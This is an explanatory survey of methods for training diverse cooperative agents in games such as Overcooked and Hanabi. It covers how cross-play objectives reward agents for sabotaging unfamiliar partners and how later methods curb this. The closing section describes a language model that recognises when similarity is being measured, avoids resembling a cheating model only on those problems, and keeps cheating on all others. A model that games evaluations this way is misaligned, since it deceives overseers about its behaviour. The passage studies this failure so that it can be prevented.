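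Cross-play ignores differences that don't matter for the task, such as those between two cooks who can swap teams without lowering the score. Researchers testing whether agents coordinate well want a small gap between the own-team score and the cross-play score (*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, 2026), but in a search for diversity, a large gap counts as success. In *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023) proved that incompatible policies can't be similar, and proposed LIPO, a method that trains agents to be incompatible. This can produce real variety. In a version of Overcooked with several recipes, eight agents from one run had preferences ranging from chopped onion to tomato and carrot salad, although some shared a favourite.

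### The objective and a fake convention

Cross-play minimisation trains each new agent to maximise

own-team score − λ × highest cross-play score with any agent already in the set,

where λ sets the weight of the second term. Sarkar and colleagues derive this from the purpose of the set, which is to contain a good match for whatever partner turns up. Adding a convention improves the expected match by at least

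p × (own-team score − highest cross-play score),

where p is the probability that a future partner uses that convention. Nobody knows p, so the training objective leaves it out.

Cross-play minimisation works well in a game where the players can't see each other's moves. Each player moves left or right three times. Random play earns one reward a quarter of the time, because many combinations of moves lead to it, and another once in 64 attempts, because it requires a single exact sequence. When Sarkar and colleagues trained pairs of conventions to differ in their actions, both almost always earned the easy reward. With cross-play minimisation, the second convention consistently earned the rare one, because another easy solution would have been fully compatible with the first.

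Players who can see each other can tell who their partner is. Suppose two cooks have to move around a counter, either clockwise or counterclockwise, without blocking each other. A third kind of agent also walks clockwise, but first puts a plate in an odd place and stops working if its partner doesn't pick up the plate. The table gives invented scores for each pairing.

| | Clockwise | Counterclockwise | Clockwise with signal |
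|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Counterclockwise | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Clockwise with signal | 0 | 0 | 9.9 |

Suppose the set already contains the clockwise agent and λ is 0.5. Another clockwise agent then scores 10 − 5 = 5, the counterclockwise agent scores 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, and the agent with the signal scores 9.9. Training therefore selects the agent with the signal over the counterclockwise agent, which is the only real alternative. Lowering λ below 0.1 would reverse that order. But once the set contains both real conventions, the fake convention with the signal scores higher than another copy of either at any λ above 0.01.

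This is possible because the factor p is missing. Hardly any future partner will put a plate in that place and refuse to work unless someone picks it up, so adding this agent to the set is almost worthless. Charakorn and colleagues' proof still holds, since an agent that stops working does act differently from one that carries on, but stopping work isn't a new way to cook.

### Why sabotage costs so little

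Sarkar and colleagues call such signals handshakes. In their Overcooked example, a partner from the same team picks up the misplaced plate, while any other partner keeps fetching onions. If the plate hasn't moved, the first cook sabotages the game, for instance by doing nothing for the rest of it.

Own-team play only trains an agent for situations that its own team gets into. If copies of the agent always pick up the plate, an ignored plate never appears in their games, and how the agent would respond to one has no effect on its own-team score. That response does affect the cross-play term, which rewards whatever makes the partner fail. Sabotage requires only one odd move in a long game, and even that may be unnecessary, since any habit that differs between teams can reveal who the partner is.

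Putting more weight on the own-team score doesn't remove the incentive to sabotage. Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROTATE* that a large enough weight ensures an agent can do well with its best partner from the start of a game. But the agent can still act incompetently in every situation that arises only with other partners. Their method therefore also rewards agents for acting competently from the states they reach with those partners during training.

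In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) measured sabotage in the card game Hanabi, where a team that loses three lives scores zero. They trained each new agent to be incompatible with one of four existing agents by having it play a quarter of its training games with that agent and reversing the reward in those games. The new agents scored almost 24 points with copies of themselves, but with the agent they had trained against, they knowingly played between 1.1 and 2.4 unplayable cards per game. They also did this 1.6 times per game with agents they had not trained with, so they had learned to sabotage strangers in general. In mixed teams, they caused an average of 2.67 of the three lost lives.

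### Hiding the partner's identity in Hanabi

Cui and colleagues' remedy, ADVERSITY, prevents the agent from identifying its partner. At every move, the method simulates a short continuation of the game. The simulated partner is usually a copy of the agent, but sometimes it is the agent that the new one should differ from, and the reward's sign is then reversed. In that case, a model also predicts the hidden cards as if that other agent had made all the earlier moves. The same visible history can therefore occur with either partner.

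The table compares the two methods for agents trained to differ from Rank Bot, which prefers hints about a card's number. Color Bot prefers hints about colour, Clone Bot imitates people, and the fourth partner, trained by off-belief learning, relies on the literal content of hints.

| Partner | Plain cross-play minimisation | ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | 23.70 | 24.33 |
| Rank Bot | 0.00 | 2.21 |
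| Color Bot | 1.09 | 19.84 |
| Clone Bot | 0.80 | 9.95 |
| Off-belief learning | 0.52 | 20.57 |

Both agents fail with Rank Bot, so the difference between an agent that has found a real alternative and one that hasn't shows up only with other partners. The agent from plain training fails with all of them, while the one from ADVERSITY works well with partners whose conventions resemble its own. It had learned to use colour hints to point out playable cards. Agents from independent runs learned nearly the same convention and scored 24.09 in cross-play with each other. ADVERSITY agents made at most 0.1 deliberately bad plays per game, which is about how many bad plays an ordinary agent makes by mistake or as a gamble.

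The method needs hidden information that the agent can reinterpret. But in Overcooked both cooks see the whole kitchen, and some situations can only arise with an unfamiliar partner, as Sarkar and colleagues point out.

### Mixed play in CoMeDi

For such games, Sarkar and colleagues developed CoMeDi, which makes sabotage expensive by adding a third kind of training game, called mixed play:

1. Pick a random moment in the game.
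2. Until then, choose at random at every step whether the new convention or an existing one controls each player. Ignore the rewards.
3. From that moment on, let the new convention control both players, and count the rewards.

The new convention is trained to maximise

own-team score − α × cross-play score + β × mixed-play score,

where α and β are weights. An ignored plate may now be the starting point of a game between two copies, and an agent that stops working there loses reward.

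The test was a game with two players on a line of five spaces. In each of two rounds, both players must move one or two spaces, and they earn a point if they land on the same space. If either steps off the line, the game ends with a large penalty. The best possible score is 2.

| Mixed-play weight β | Own-team score | Cross-play score | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Perfect cross-play games |
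|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 24% |

Without mixed play, the second convention had the lowest cross-play score, partly because it sometimes stepped off the line. It also scored somewhat lower with its own team, because signalling takes up much of a two-round game. At β = 0.5, it played perfectly with itself and stayed on the line. At β = 1, mixed play began to suppress the real difference too, and about a quarter of cross-play games were perfect.

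### The study with human partners

Sarkar and colleagues also trained sets of eight conventions for two Overcooked kitchens, and then trained one agent per set to draw on its conventions. Twenty-five people played two 40-second rounds with every agent in each kitchen. The table shows the average number of dishes served.

| Agent | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 2.08 | 3.68 |
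| Conventions that differ in their actions | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| Cross-play minimisation alone | 2.48 | 4.28 |
| CoMeDi | 3.68 | 4.72 |

CoMeDi did best in both kitchens. It also beat an expert human partner, who averaged 3.25 dishes in the Coordination Ring with eight other people, though the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.045).

It is less clear that the absence of sabotage explains the result. The final agent learned partly by playing with itself and partly by imitating games in which both players followed the same convention. It therefore never saw how players following a convention act with a partner who doesn't, and would not have copied any sabotage. CoMeDi's conventions were also better at the game. In the Coordination Ring, teams using them served 4.9 to 6.0 dishes, compared with 2.8 to 4.6 for teams using conventions from cross-play minimisation alone.

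Mixed play also prepares agents for more situations, which may matter more than variety in conventions. Sarkar and colleagues estimate that 20 of the 25 players in the Coordination Ring mostly followed the convention that self-play had found, yet the self-play agent did worst with them. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) added states to training that might arise with unknown partners. They concluded that failures with new partners in Overcooked come largely from unfamiliar situations rather than more sophisticated coordination problems.

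### Sabotage that survives mixed play

Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that mixed play fails if agents can signal to each other without losing reward. Two agents that can exchange meaningless messages at every step can repeat their handshake as soon as a mixed-play game switches to own-team play, and sabotage the game whenever they don't get the expected reply.

Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, measured how often sabotage remains with CoMeDi. They trained eight agents in turn on a game where agents had to meet at one of four points but could end the game early by leaving the area. They counted these early endings in cross-play as sabotage. The first six agents never sabotaged, but the seventh did so in 17.5% of games and the eighth in 57%. With four meeting points, the later agents may have run out of real alternatives,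 as in the example with the two cooks.

Averaged over all eight agents, the sabotage rate was 59% with LIPO and 9% with CoMeDi. Loo and colleagues reduced it to 1.1% by simulating own-team games from every state reached in cross-play, instead of from one random state per game. But their agents earned only 21.5 points with their own team, compared with 30.7 for CoMeDi's.

### Sabotage without recognition

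An agent can sabotage others even if it has no way to recognise them. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a game in which one player picks a row of a table, the other picks a column, and both receive the number where the row and column meet.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

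The two real conventions are A with C and B with E. Each earns 1, and mixed teams earn 0. If the first team plays D instead of C, it earns only 0.9, but a mixed team that plays B and D earns −1. Suppose training maximises the sum of the two own-team scores minus λ times the sum of the two cross-play scores. The real conventions then score 2 and the version with D scores 1.9 + λ, so training favours D once λ exceeds 0.1.

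D is worse than C whatever the partner does. Each player moves once and observes nothing beforehand, so making own-team games look like cross-play can't prevent the sabotage. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that both ADVERSITY and CoMeDi would choose D.

Their solution allows an agent to adopt a policy only if it is the best response to at least one possible partner. C is the best response to A, and E is the best response to B, but D is never the best response. Two agents can therefore still be incompatible, but only through choices that a self-interested player might make.

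Rational Policy Gradient enforces this rule indirectly. Each agent trains with a partner called a manipulator and tries only to score as highly as possible with it. The manipulator tries to make the agents score badly with one another, but it can do so only through what it teaches its agent. For example, it can walk counterclockwise so that its agent learns to do the same, but it can't reward the agent for blocking a stranger. The method chooses what to teach by calculating how a change in the manipulator's behaviour would alter the agent's next learning step. The manipulators are not needed after training.

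### How much diversity one kitchen holds

Lauffer and colleagues compared their method with CoMeDi and plain cross-play minimisation in the Cramped Room, one of the kitchens from the human study.

| Method | Own-team reward | Cross-play reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-play minimisation | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Rational Policy Gradient | 240 | 240 |

Agents from the first two methods stood in front of the plate dispenser so that a stranger couldn't finish any dishes. By the usual measure, this sabotage registered as almost completely incompatible conventions. The agents from Rational Policy Gradient worked together perfectly, so Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen allows very little genuine diversity. They note that *Who Needs to Know?* had already shown how little coordination Overcooked requires.

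The conclusion needs some qualification. The method includes a small amount of training between the agents so that they don't fail merely because a partner is unfamiliar, but this training also makes them more compatible. In the same kitchen, a related version of the method found a sensible partner with which an agent trained by self-play scored only 4.6 instead of 240, because the agent expected both cooks to circle clockwise and the partner went counterclockwise. Different conventions do exist there, but a capable agent can apparently adapt to either without scoring lower.

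This casts doubt on other low cross-play scores from the Cramped Room. Loo and colleagues report that agents trained with their full method score 10.2 dishes with their own team and 0.4 in cross-play, and they present the gap as evidence of diversity. They measured sabotage directly only in the game with the meeting points, so sabotage could explain some of this gap too. Researchers still use CoMeDi to supply test partners, as in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026). If some of these partners sabotage strangers, a low score with them is weak evidence about the agent being tested.

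Rational Policy Gradient did find different strategies where the game had them. In a game where players collect red or green coins and earn a reward for matching colours, it produced one agent for each colour. In cross-play, the two first collected different colours, then one switched and they earned part of the reward. CoMeDi reduced the cross-play reward to zero. When Lauffer and colleagues added a square that takes points from both players whenever either stands on it, CoMeDi's agent learned to stand on it in cross-play, while Rational Policy Gradient's agents avoided it.

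The method takes about three times as long as plain cross-play minimisation, and its estimates are so noisy that it needs large batches of games. There is also no proof that training always ends with policies that satisfy the rule.

### When an agent can recognise the test

Penalising an agent for similarity can teach it to detect when similarity is being measured. This can happen if the agent can tell the measurement situations from ordinary ones and its behaviour in them barely affects the rest of its reward. Cross-play with strangers meets both conditions. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a method that pushes a learner away from a known hack. Their method avoids the problem because it compares the hack with the learner's ordinary behaviour, so the learner has no separate test to recognise.

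A designer could easily reintroduce the problem by giving a language model and a model known to cheat the same fixed set of programming problems, and penalising the first whenever their solutions are alike. The first model could learn to solve those problems differently and keep cheating on all others. If the designer instead measured similarity on a random sample of ordinary tasks, the model couldn't tell which tasks were being measured. But the game with the useless column D shows that even this isn't always enough, because an agent may accept a small loss everywhere if the reward for being different is larger.
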